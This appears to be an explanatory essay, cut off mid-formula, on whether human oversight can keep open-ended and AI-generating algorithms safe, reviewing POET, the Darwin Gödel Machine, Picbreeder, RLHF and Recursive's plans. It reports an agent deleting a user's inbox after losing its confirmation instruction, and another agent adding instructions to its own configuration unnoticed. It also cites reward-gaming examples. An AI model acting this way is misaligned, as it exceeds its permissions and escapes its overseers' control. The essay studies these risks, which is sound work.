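# Human oversight as a safeguard for open-ended and AI-generating algorithms

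## What open-ended and AI-generating algorithms are

An open-ended algorithm is a computer process that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. These products, which researchers call artifacts, may be programs, proofs, designs, training tasks or AI systems. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer writes down an objective, such as the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly, and the computer adjusts the classifier's parameters to raise that score. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions under which many different things can emerge, without naming a desired result in advance.

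The idea of open-ended algorithms comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. In Tierra, a system from 1991, a hand-written program copied itself inside a shared computer memory, and its descendants evolved into parasites and then hyperparasites. Some researchers now expect a process like this to lead to AI that surpasses people, and several of them have suggested that people in the loop could steer it and keep it safe. Assessing that suggestion requires knowing what the loop consists of and which parts a person could take over.

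### Building AI by hand, or generating it

The most explicit plan for reaching general AI this way is Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune uses "general AI" to mean, roughly, AI at least as smart as people. The paper contrasts two routes to it. On the manual route, which most of the field was following, researchers first discover the parts that an intelligent machine might need, such as attention mechanisms, external memory and ways of exploring, and then someone assembles them. Clune doubts the assembly more than the discovery, because the parts interact, and one that works well with some parts fails with others. The notable attempts to combine parts had until then used around six to thirteen, while general AI might need dozens or hundreds. Combining that many could take an effort on the scale of the Apollo program.

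An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn by search how to produce general AI, with people supplying only the starting ingredients and a great deal of computation. Clune has two main reasons for taking the idea seriously. One is that learned components have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook these detectors. The other reason is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence once, which shows that it is possible. Evolution is a weak guide to how much computation this takes, though, because it had a planet and billions of years. Clune leaves open how much a distilled version would need.

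The plan has three pillars. The first is learned architectures, where a program searches for the wiring of a neural network, which engineers used to design. The second is learned learning algorithms, where an outer process trains a network over many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. This process either finds starting weights from which ordinary training is fast or lets the network's internal activity carry out the learning. The third is generated environments, where the algorithm invents the tasks and worlds in which its agents train, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune thought this pillar was the hardest and least studied.

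Generating environments that push agents towards higher intelligence would require a measure of intelligence, and even a good measure would give no guidance early on. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder has no basis for choosing between them. Selecting for a score can also lead away from the goal. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar. Clune therefore prefers an open-ended process for ambitious goals, and expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to some generated challenge. On this view, no formal test for general AI is necessary because "we will know it when we see it", which is an appeal to human judgment at the end of the process.

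Still, the two ideas are separate. An AI-GA could be given the single task of passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. It would halt when it succeeded, so it would not be open-ended. A program that generated musical innovations forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI.

### One turn of the loop

Many open-ended systems keep an archive of past artifacts. They repeatedly pick a parent from the archive, vary it, test the result, and either keep or discard it. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) is a small example whose full method is published, and Clune presented it as an early step towards the third pillar.

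*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) grew a population of obstacle courses together with a population of small neural networks, each of which controlled a two-legged walker on one course in a two-dimensional simulation. A few numbers described each course's gap width, stump height, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. A run began with a single pair, a flat course and a network with random weights.

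A course could become a parent once its walker scored 200 on it, a little below the 230 that counted as solving it. The program picked parents at random from the eligible courses, copied their numbers and raised or lowered some of them, for example by 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width. It made 512 children and gave each a copy of the parent's walker. It discarded a child as too hard for now if the copied walker scored below 50 on it, and as too easy if the walker scored above 300. It ranked the rest by novelty, the average distance between a child's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all courses ever admitted. The program also tested walkers from the other courses on each candidate and assigned it the best performer. It admitted new courses up to a limit and, once the active population exceeded its cap (20 in the main experiments), retired the oldest.

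Meanwhile every walker kept training on its own course, and the program regularly checked whether a walker from another course would do better there. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, the program created a new version of the flat course with small stumps. A copy of the crouching walker kept stumbling on them, but several hundred iterations later it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program moved this upright walker back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. Nobody could have predicted that training on stumps would improve walking on flat ground. Researchers call such an intermediate stage a stepping stone.

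Wang and colleagues also trained walkers from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved. On three of these, the best of five attempts scored only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Training on a steadily harder sequence of courses often worked for the easier targets but failed for the more difficult ones. The comparison favours POET somewhat, because it had already solved every target course. Stronger evidence comes from another control, in which POET ran without transfers between courses and solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

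People chose the thresholds and the types of obstacle in advance. The program then did all the selecting, with no person judging a course or a walker. Those choices also limited what the program could produce, since every course had to be built from gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimization.

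POET differs from the general pattern in that it picks parents from its active courses and uses its archive of retired ones only to measure novelty. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows the pattern more closely, and its artifacts are AI agents that write software. The archive starts with one agent. The program favours parents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of selection. The chosen parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and stores it if it runs and can still edit code. An agent with a poor score can therefore stay in the archive and become an ancestor of a better one. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one coding benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model inside the agents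 did not change during this time. It dated from 2024, so these figures are now old.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. They did not let the agents change the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) objects that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors improve themselves mainly at coding. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer system can also modify its procedure for making modifications.

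### Novelty, learnability and the observer

People long used "open-ended" loosely for anything that kept producing interesting things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gave the term a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer who has seen those up to time t predicts the one that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

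Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed. If someone stops studying a system after its tenth artifact and predicts the twentieth with an average error of 3, some later artifact, perhaps the thirty-fifth, must give that person an average error above 3, and a still later one must give a larger error again. The learnability condition holds the target artifact fixed while the observer's knowledge grows, so a person who has studied fifteen artifacts must predict the twentieth better than one who has studied ten.

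Two imaginary televisions show why neither condition is enough alone. The first displays uniform random noise. The system is learnable because a viewer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing less predictable ever appears. Only pure chance remains, and the average error stops rising. On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a new channel with its own arbitrary statistics. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but a longer history does not help because the old channels carry no information about the next. Hughes and colleagues count neither television as open-ended. They consider POET open-ended for a human observer because random changes yield courses that nobody expected, while each change is small enough for a course's ancestry to be a good guide to it.

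Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but can learn nothing from them, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight understands them all and is never surprised. The system is open-ended only for the student. Similarly, a being that knew perfect play would find nothing new in a program that teaches itself Go. An average player would find plenty that was new, but would at some point stop learning because the winning moves would no longer suggest anything the player could use. The observer also chooses the error measure, which determines which features of an artifact count as interesting, but must choose it before knowing anything about the system.

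A system may also be open-ended only for a time. AdA, an agent that trains on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept producing surprises for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. They also did not count the foundation models of 2024, the large networks behind today's chatbots, as open-ended, because an observer who had modelled the fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts much the same definition but places many current systems, such as language models with a lasting memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

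The two conditions don't require the artifacts to be good. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers found simple strategies, within reach of amateurs, that beat superhuman Go programs, so a process can be novel and learnable and still leave large weaknesses in what it produces. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the related objection that an agent might produce new and learnable behaviour forever without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They propose measuring useful information instead, defined as the minimum an agent must know about its environment to choose an action that earns a given level of average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are always enough to identify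 the best one. An endless row of switches can be open-ended if most of them lose money and the agent has to keep finding out which ones pay.

Their definition captures improvement, which the older one misses, but it presupposes a reward, and POET as a whole has none. It also doesn't include an observer, so the definition by Hughes and colleagues is more useful for questions about human oversight, though learning from an artifact is different from being able to judge it.

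### Alignment and preference-based training

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. A system can have no bugs and do well by its own measure, yet still fail to do what those people wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. In directed search, the written objective usually describes what the designer wants fairly directly, but in open-ended search it is further from the designer's goal, because the designer may hope for useful intelligence while the program rewards something like survival in a simulated world.

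Preference-based training is a common way to handle goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the preference model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 for A means about 88 percent. The engineers then adjust the original system so that its answers score highly. At this stage the preference model's scores replace human judgments, which allows far more answers to be scored than people could read. Those scores are based only on people's choices between outputs they have already seen.

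## What the proposals say human oversight can do

Researchers who suggest keeping people in the loop of an open-ended algorithm have been cautious about what this would achieve. Much of the discussion is in four papers from 2019 to 2026. The earliest does not propose human oversight, and none of the four claims that it would make such a system safe.

### Clune's warning

The paper that introduced AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) argued that they are a more dangerous route to general AI than building it by hand, because an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than ours. Its author, Clune, thought success unlikely any time soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but also thought that a set of ingredients that had done little until then might suddenly work once somebody combined them with enough computation. A researcher could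 start an experiment, go to bed and learn only afterwards that it had succeeded. This counts against any safeguard that depends on somebody noticing in time.

Clune also expected people to have less control over the values of the resulting AI. The same incentives that make the search succeed may make its products dangerous. If a researcher copied natural selection by making agents compete to survive in a simulated world, violence and deception might help an agent win, and the search would then favour those behaviours. The researcher might not realise that the rules rewarded them. If fierce competition were the faster method, or people believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

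An AI-GA would probably also produce one very large black box, whereas people who build a machine part by part learn something about what each part does. Clune conceded that this difference might not matter in the end, because ordinary neural networks are already so hard to interpret. But safety depends most on how well people understand an AI around the time it becomes very powerful, and working out afterwards how it functions could take many years.

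Clune calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs. He asks their developers to stay in constant contact with safety researchers, and ideally to do such research themselves, and he tells every scientist in the area to take precautions. He does not specify the precautions or propose human steering. He does mention an experiment in which people defined the changing goals of a search for pictures, but the finding was that the networks encoding the pictures became smaller and more modular.

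Clune left open how to keep the generated environments relevant to people. He suggested building them all in a simulator with our laws of physics, which would make the skills agents learn there easier for us to understand. He also suggested giving the generator internet access so that it could set tasks from real images, videos and textbooks, which might help the resulting AI communicate better with people. In both cases, people would decide before the run starts and would not judge its results.

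### One hope among several research problems

A year later, Clune raised the idea of human oversight in a paper with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman. They call human input "one hope" for making open-ended search safer. A person might select which artifacts survive, change the incentives during the search, stop an agent before it causes harm, or keep breeding the products after the search ends. The paper makes all four suggestions in a single sentence, in a part that proposes benchmarks for comparing methods.

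In support, Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, which combined an automatic search for novelty with human selection, in which a person decides which artifacts the search keeps and builds on. The human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that similar studies could investigate whether such hybrids also give safer products, so they treat the safety benefit as untested.

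Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that interactive search can take too much human time to be practical. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 512 courses in one of POET's batches would need almost an hour and a half. They therefore want to find out which kinds of human input have the most effect for the time they take. They propose testing whether preference models, which had already worked in directed search, could also guide open-ended search.

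Even constant human oversight would influence some parts of the process only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that an algorithm may not reward what its designer wants, and that agents able to learn may not pursue what the algorithm rewards. Natural evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction, and hunger is one of the drives that animals evolved as a result. Hunger helped our ancestors reproduce in the conditions they lived in, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Similarly, changing the incentives during a run changes what the algorithm rewards, but may not change the agents' own drives. Selecting agents for good behaviour has a related weakness, because two agents with different drives can behave alike until their circumstances change.

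Breeding has the best record of the four interventions. People bred wolves into dogs, and one experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone worse. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders worked with captive animals and selected for a trait they could see. Changing the incentives of a running search is more like releasing the toads, because the effects pass through many interactions before anyone can observe them.

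Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to test whether anyone can steer an open-ended search. Researchers could run a search for a while, split it into copies that continue with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. They could also build a small world, specify the desired outcome exactly, and train a controller to choose incentives that lead the search there. If the controller failed even with an exact goal, a person with a vaguer goal would have little reason to expect better results. Even a successful controller would not solve the problem of expressing human wishes in code.

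The authors say they can offer few confident recommendations, and they compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy. They are not sure that tight control is desirable. Human reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people then used it to question the drives evolution had given them. Much of what we value, such as art, justice and love, would disappear if we organised society purely to maximise reproduction. On this view, it may be good for agents in an open-ended search to outgrow the incentives that produced them. An overseer who removed every such agent would lose this benefit, but letting them continue would mean relying on their values to turn out well.

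### Understanding an artifact and guiding the search

Hughes and colleagues treat oversight as two separate problems. People need to understand, at least partly, why a new artifact is significant, because otherwise their feedback is uninformed. They also need a way for their feedback to guide the system.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people if its artifacts become too complex for them to learn from. They conclude that any system worth building should help its human observers keep learning from what it produces. Developers could build tools that explain the artifacts automatically, although these tools would have to keep up as the system grows more complex and eventually be able to explain anything. Developers could also favour designs that are easier to interpret, or whose purpose is to teach people.

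Developers have a practical reason to want systems that people can follow, since an incomprehensible one is less useful. But this incentive does not protect anyone from a system that has already become incomprehensible, because the program can keep running and its artifacts can still have effects. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI, with a better memory than ours, might judge itself to be open-ended long after people had lost track of it. For safety, they want the human observer to take precedence.

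Guiding an open-ended search is harder than directing an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. An engineer can change the agent's objective, but open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change, and they are increasingly unpredictable by design. Hughes and colleagues describe humans in the loop as "one possibility" for guiding the search. Their precedent is Picbreeder, a 2008 website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. Picbreeder is good evidence that human choices can drive an open-ended search, but weak evidence about safety, because anyone can judge a picture at a glance and an ugly picture does no harm.

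They add that a complete solution would also have to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention, which is hard to do. If a system has produced a million artifacts and shows a person twenty, the person can choose only among those twenty, so the program that picked them has already done most of the selection.

How to direct an open-ended system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem, according to Hughes and colleagues. In a domain as broad as all of mathematics, an undirected system may spend its time on obscure theorems, while a closely directed one may produce only what its user already had in mind. Their definition does not settle how much direction is too much, because its observer watches and predicts but cannot intervene. A person who selects parents becomes part of the process, and later artifacts depend on that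 person's choices. The conditions of novelty and learnability therefore apply more naturally to a second person who only watches.

Hughes and colleagues treat solutions to these problems as minimum specifications for any system they would want built. Even these may not be enough, because people and AI together could produce failures that neither would produce alone. The researchers assume that some of these failures will be impossible to foresee, so they want techniques for noticing them and responding quickly.

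### A central role with two limits

*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, gives people the largest role of these proposals. It argues that human involvement is a central part of oversight because humans ultimately define what is safe and desirable. A person could monitor the artifacts the search produces, choose which ones it carries into later rounds, intervene when something looks unsafe, or use feedback to steer the search towards valuable areas.

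They then argue that this is not enough, because the system produces too much for people to check and complex artifacts are difficult to evaluate. More reviewers or sensible sampling would help with the quantity, but not beyond the evaluation limit, the point at which a person can no longer tell good or safe artifacts from bad ones. An approval can also go out of date, because later artifacts may differ greatly from the ones a person checked.

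Most of the oversight that Sheth and colleagues describe is therefore automatic. Monitors that need little compute would screen every artifact and pass doubtful ones to more capable supervisors. Other AI systems, possibly open-ended themselves, would evolve alongside the main one and specialise in assessing its safety. They also point to scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. People would still set the standard, but machines would do much of the checking, and a person at the top would see only the cases that the monitors passed on.

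Two incidents with OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, show how human control can fail. In one, the agent had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these agents as precursors of open-ended AI rather than examples of it, and two reported incidents are little evidence of how often such failures occur. Still, the failures were basic, because the user had no working way to stop the first agent and nobody was checking the second closely enough.

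Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is partly plausible because human review takes time. Their main illustration is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures are consistent with the trilemma, but also with careless development, so they do not establish that a system must be slower or less inventive to be safer.

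Some sceptics think that open-ended systems are inherently too difficult to constrain, or that effective constraints would make them useless. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict development broadly and that responsible deployment requires studying the risks early. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not answer the sceptics, because the research might show that they are right. Sheth and colleagues describe their proposals as research directions, not complete solutions.

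### What Recursive has promised

In 2026, Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, were building a self-improving system at Recursive, a company they helped found. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported that the company launched publicly in May at a valuation of $4.65 billion.

On its home page at the time, Recursive said the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company planned to start with AI research and then extend the approach to every other science. It modeled the approach on biological and cultural evolution, which it described as processes that grow an archive of interestingly different discoveries, each building on earlier ones.

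In July, Recursive signed a multi-year agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. The joint press release, Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), describes a loop in which the AI itself proposes ideas, runs experiments, validates the results and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. Socher speaks of research loops that "run autonomously". By the time of the agreement, the system had set records on three benchmarks for AI research and engineering. On one of them, it beat a human record from a leaderboard that had run for two years.

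People still take part in Recursive's development work. *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team of people and agents built Flint, a 40-billion-parameter coding model, in under four months. The automated research system helped develop nearly every part of the process.

On its home page, Recursive also promises to prioritise safety throughout and to maximise the benefits while reducing the risks, but it gives no method for doing so and no role to human overseers. Socher is more specific in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), where he says the company has enough control because its people define the rewards and the environments.

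The Decoder reports that Rocktäschel explains Recursive's purpose using the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point where knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or make sense of it. The company wants to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method. The 2024 paper he co-wrote said that people must understand at least part of what an open-ended system produces if they are to guide it. The two positions are compatible only if the automated system can also explain its discoveries well enough for people to oversee it, which the paper listed as an unsolved problem.

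Clune gives a longer justification in the May 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and help repair the environment, and Clune thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Clune also argues that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should work on it and do so carefully. Clune adds that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by automatically searching for surprising abilities and failures in AI models so that developers can understand and fix them. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful.

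The 2019 paper already included the arguments from benefit and inevitability, and in it Clune struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. Both arguments concern whether to work on self-improving AI, and even if they are correct, they do not explain how anyone would control the result. The argument from inevitability also does not establish when self-improving AI will arrive. If a well-funded company brings it forward by several years, other researchers have less time to work out how to make it safe.

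The argument from automated testing describes a method that could find dangers no person would have thought to look for, which human selection cannot do. But a test can only examine an AI that already exists, and someone must still decide which of the behaviours it finds are failures. The essay cites the 2020 paper on the risks of open-ended algorithms but does not take up any of its four suggestions for human input. Recursive may still use human checks, since Clune was explaining a personal decision, not the company's procedures. But the essay's public case for safety relies on the developers' care and on automated tests, with no specific role for a person in the loop.

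### Where a person could act

Together, these sources suggest five points at which a person could influence an open-ended system. The first, setting rewards and environments, does not require judging individual artifacts, but the designer must foresee what the incentives will lead to. At the other four, a person or a model trained on human choices has to tell good artifacts from bad ones. The table shows what each intervention could look like in POET.

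| Where a person acts | What this could mean in POET | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rewards and environments | Deciding which obstacles a course may contain and what earns a walker points | Ecoffet and colleagues, including changes during a run; Socher, quoted by Lichtenberg |
| Selecting parents | Choosing which courses the program copies and varies | Ecoffet and colleagues; Hughes and colleagues; Sheth and colleagues |
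| Training a preference model | Comparing pairs of courses so that a model can score the rest | Ecoffet and colleagues; Sheth and colleagues, who want the model to adapt as the system changes |
| Vetoing or stopping | Removing a walker or halting the run | Ecoffet and colleagues; Sheth and colleagues |
| Approving release | Deciding whether a trained walker may control a real robot | Sheth and colleagues, indirectly, through sandboxes and mandatory audits |

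## From human selection to a learned model of human preference

A person can steer an open-ended search by choosing which artifacts become the parents of the next ones. When a search produces more artifacts than people can look at, a preference model trained on human comparisons or human writing can choose instead. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on artifacts that are easy to judge, such as pictures, short stories and simulated robots.

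### Selection by hand

Computer scientists use the term "interactive evolution" for breeding by eye. A program shows a panel of candidates, often about a dozen, and the user picks the ones worth keeping. The program then mutates and combines these to fill the next panel. Most systems follow the layout of Biomorphs, Richard Dawkins's 1986 program in which users bred stick figures resembling insects and other creatures. The user never has to write down a goal, and can change direction when something unexpected appears.

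Picbreeder, which Secretan, Stanley and colleagues described in 2008, let each visitor continue from pictures that earlier visitors had bred. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 evolved images and over 1,000 users after seven years. Sharing the pictures was important because people tire quickly. A typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations, according to Woolley and Stanley's *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (2014). One Picbreeder image of a skull took 74 generations and one of a car took 106, so each needed a chain of users.

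In earlier work, Woolley and Stanley took images that people had evolved on Picbreeder and ran the same evolutionary algorithm automatically, with each image as a fixed target. The algorithm failed to recreate them. Woolley and Stanley take this as a sign that people are unusually good at recognising promising stepping stones, which may look nothing like the eventual result.

A 2014 experiment combined human selection with novelty search, an automatic method that rewards an artifact for behaving unlike earlier ones. Users get tired, and novelty search can explore unproductively when there are very many ways to be different, so each can make up for a weakness in the other.

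The artifacts were simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, which could sense only nearby walls and the direction of the goal. It had 400 time steps to reach the goal. The mazes were deceptive because they had dead ends close to the goal. A program that rewards robots for ending near the goal therefore tends to breed robots that drive into a dead end and stay there. Novelty search avoids this by ignoring the goal. It measures a robot's novelty much as POET did, here using the average distance from the robot's final position to the 15 nearest final positions of other robots.

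In the combined version, the user saw the paths of 12 robots, selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred the next 12 robots directly. "Novelty" ran a novelty search in the background, starting from 250 variations of the selected robots, until it found 12 with new behaviours. "Optimize" ran an automatic search that rewarded closeness to the goal, which is useful once a robot is past the dead ends.

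Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each bred five successful robots for a medium maze and five for a hard one. The table shows how many robots each method tested, on average over 30 runs, before one reached the goal.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Human selection without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
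| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Automatic reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Automatic reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Seeing the way through the maze could have given the users an advantage, so Woolley and Stanley included an automatic search that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. On the hard maze, this search still tested more than three times as many robots as the combined method. Users without novelty search could also see the maze, but they needed an average of 1,180 button presses to solve the hard one, compared with 32 for users with novelty search. It is fairly clear that the combined method had an advantage, but its size is uncertain because the numbers varied widely between runs and the users were practitioners.

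Over the 32 button presses, with 12 robots on the screen each time, a user saw roughly 400 of the 7,481 robots that an average run tested, or about 5 percent. The program had already tested these robots before showing them. This does no harm in a simulated maze, but if an artifact could cause damage during its test, human selection would come too late to prevent it and could only influence the artifact's descendants.

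### What it costs to judge everything

Suppose a search produces 10,000 artifacts a day and a person judges each one once. At 30 seconds per judgment, this takes about 83 hours a day, or eleven people working eight-hour days. Thirty seconds may be realistic for a picture or a robot's path, but a long program or a proof might take two hours to check. Checking 10,000 of those would take 20,000 hours a day, or 2,500 people. A second opinion on each artifact doubles the work.

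The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of artifacts. A company that doubles its computing power, and so its output, would also have to double its staff of reviewers, and reviewers who can check a proof are harder to find than computers.

Reviewing only a sample takes less time. Reviewing 1 percent of the two-hour artifacts takes 200 hours, or eight hours each for 25 people, and leaves 9,900 artifacts unseen. A sample this small may be enough to steer a search, because the search needs only some good parents, and the maze users did well after seeing a small share of the robots. It is much less adequate for safety, because if ten of the 10,000 artifacts are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

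Another way to get more judgments is to pay people for them. Lehman and Miikkulainen did this in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, hiring workers on online labour markets to make the selections in experiments that evolved attractive images. This avoids exhausting a single user, but every judgment still takes a person's time.

### Training a model on comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the human work by training a model to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer. Its agents played video games and controlled simulated robots. The method became the basis of today's RLHF.

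While the agent practises, the program cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and these rewards add up to the clip's score. The program then uses the same formula as standard RLHF to convert the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person prefers one to the other.

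If clip a scores 3 and clip b scores 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers a is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if the person picks b, so a surprising choice changes the network more.

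People sometimes answer carelessly, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 and caps the predicted probability at 95 percent, however far apart the scores are.

Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible. As the agent's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips, and these comparisons improve the scoring network. To make good use of people's time, Christiano and colleagues trained three scoring networks and asked mainly about pairs the networks disagreed on. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which questions would be informative, and in some tasks this method worked worse than picking pairs at random.

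On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the true reward, because people rewarded it for any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, it never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

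People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments, usually taking three to five seconds to answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The labor was this cheap because the judgments were quick. If each artifact took two hours to assess, a learned model would still reduce the number of judgments people had to make, but it would not make each judgment easier.

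The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the scoring network learned only part of what people wanted, because the agent later behaved in ways that none of the early clips showed. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

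This is a serious problem for open-ended search. Christiano and colleagues asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, halving the rate each time total practice doubled. That is reasonable for an agent settling into one task, but an open-ended search does not settle, so its need for fresh human judgments may not decline.

The newer *SP3O* (2026) leaves out the separate scoring network. It uses preferences between clips to estimate how much better one clip is than the other, and updates the agent directly from these estimates. This removes a model that can be wrong, but someone still has to compare the clips.

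### Learning from people what counts as different

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed using a preference model to guide an open-ended search. The search program has to decide which artifacts are good, which are different enough to keep and which task to try next, and it could use the model for any of these decisions.

Quality-diversity algorithms are a natural place to try this, because they search for a collection of good and varied artifacts. A common one, MAP-Elites, divides its archive into cells. For walking robots, each cell might cover a range of heights and weights. A new robot enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the robot already there. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the best quality scores from every cell, so it rises when the search improves an artifact or fills a new cell. Normally an engineer has to write the measure of quality and the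 measures that define the cells.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, replaced the hand-written measures of difference with judgments of similarity. An evaluator sees three artifacts and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. A model then places the artifacts as points in a space so that distances match these answers. If the second is more similar, the penalty is

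max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

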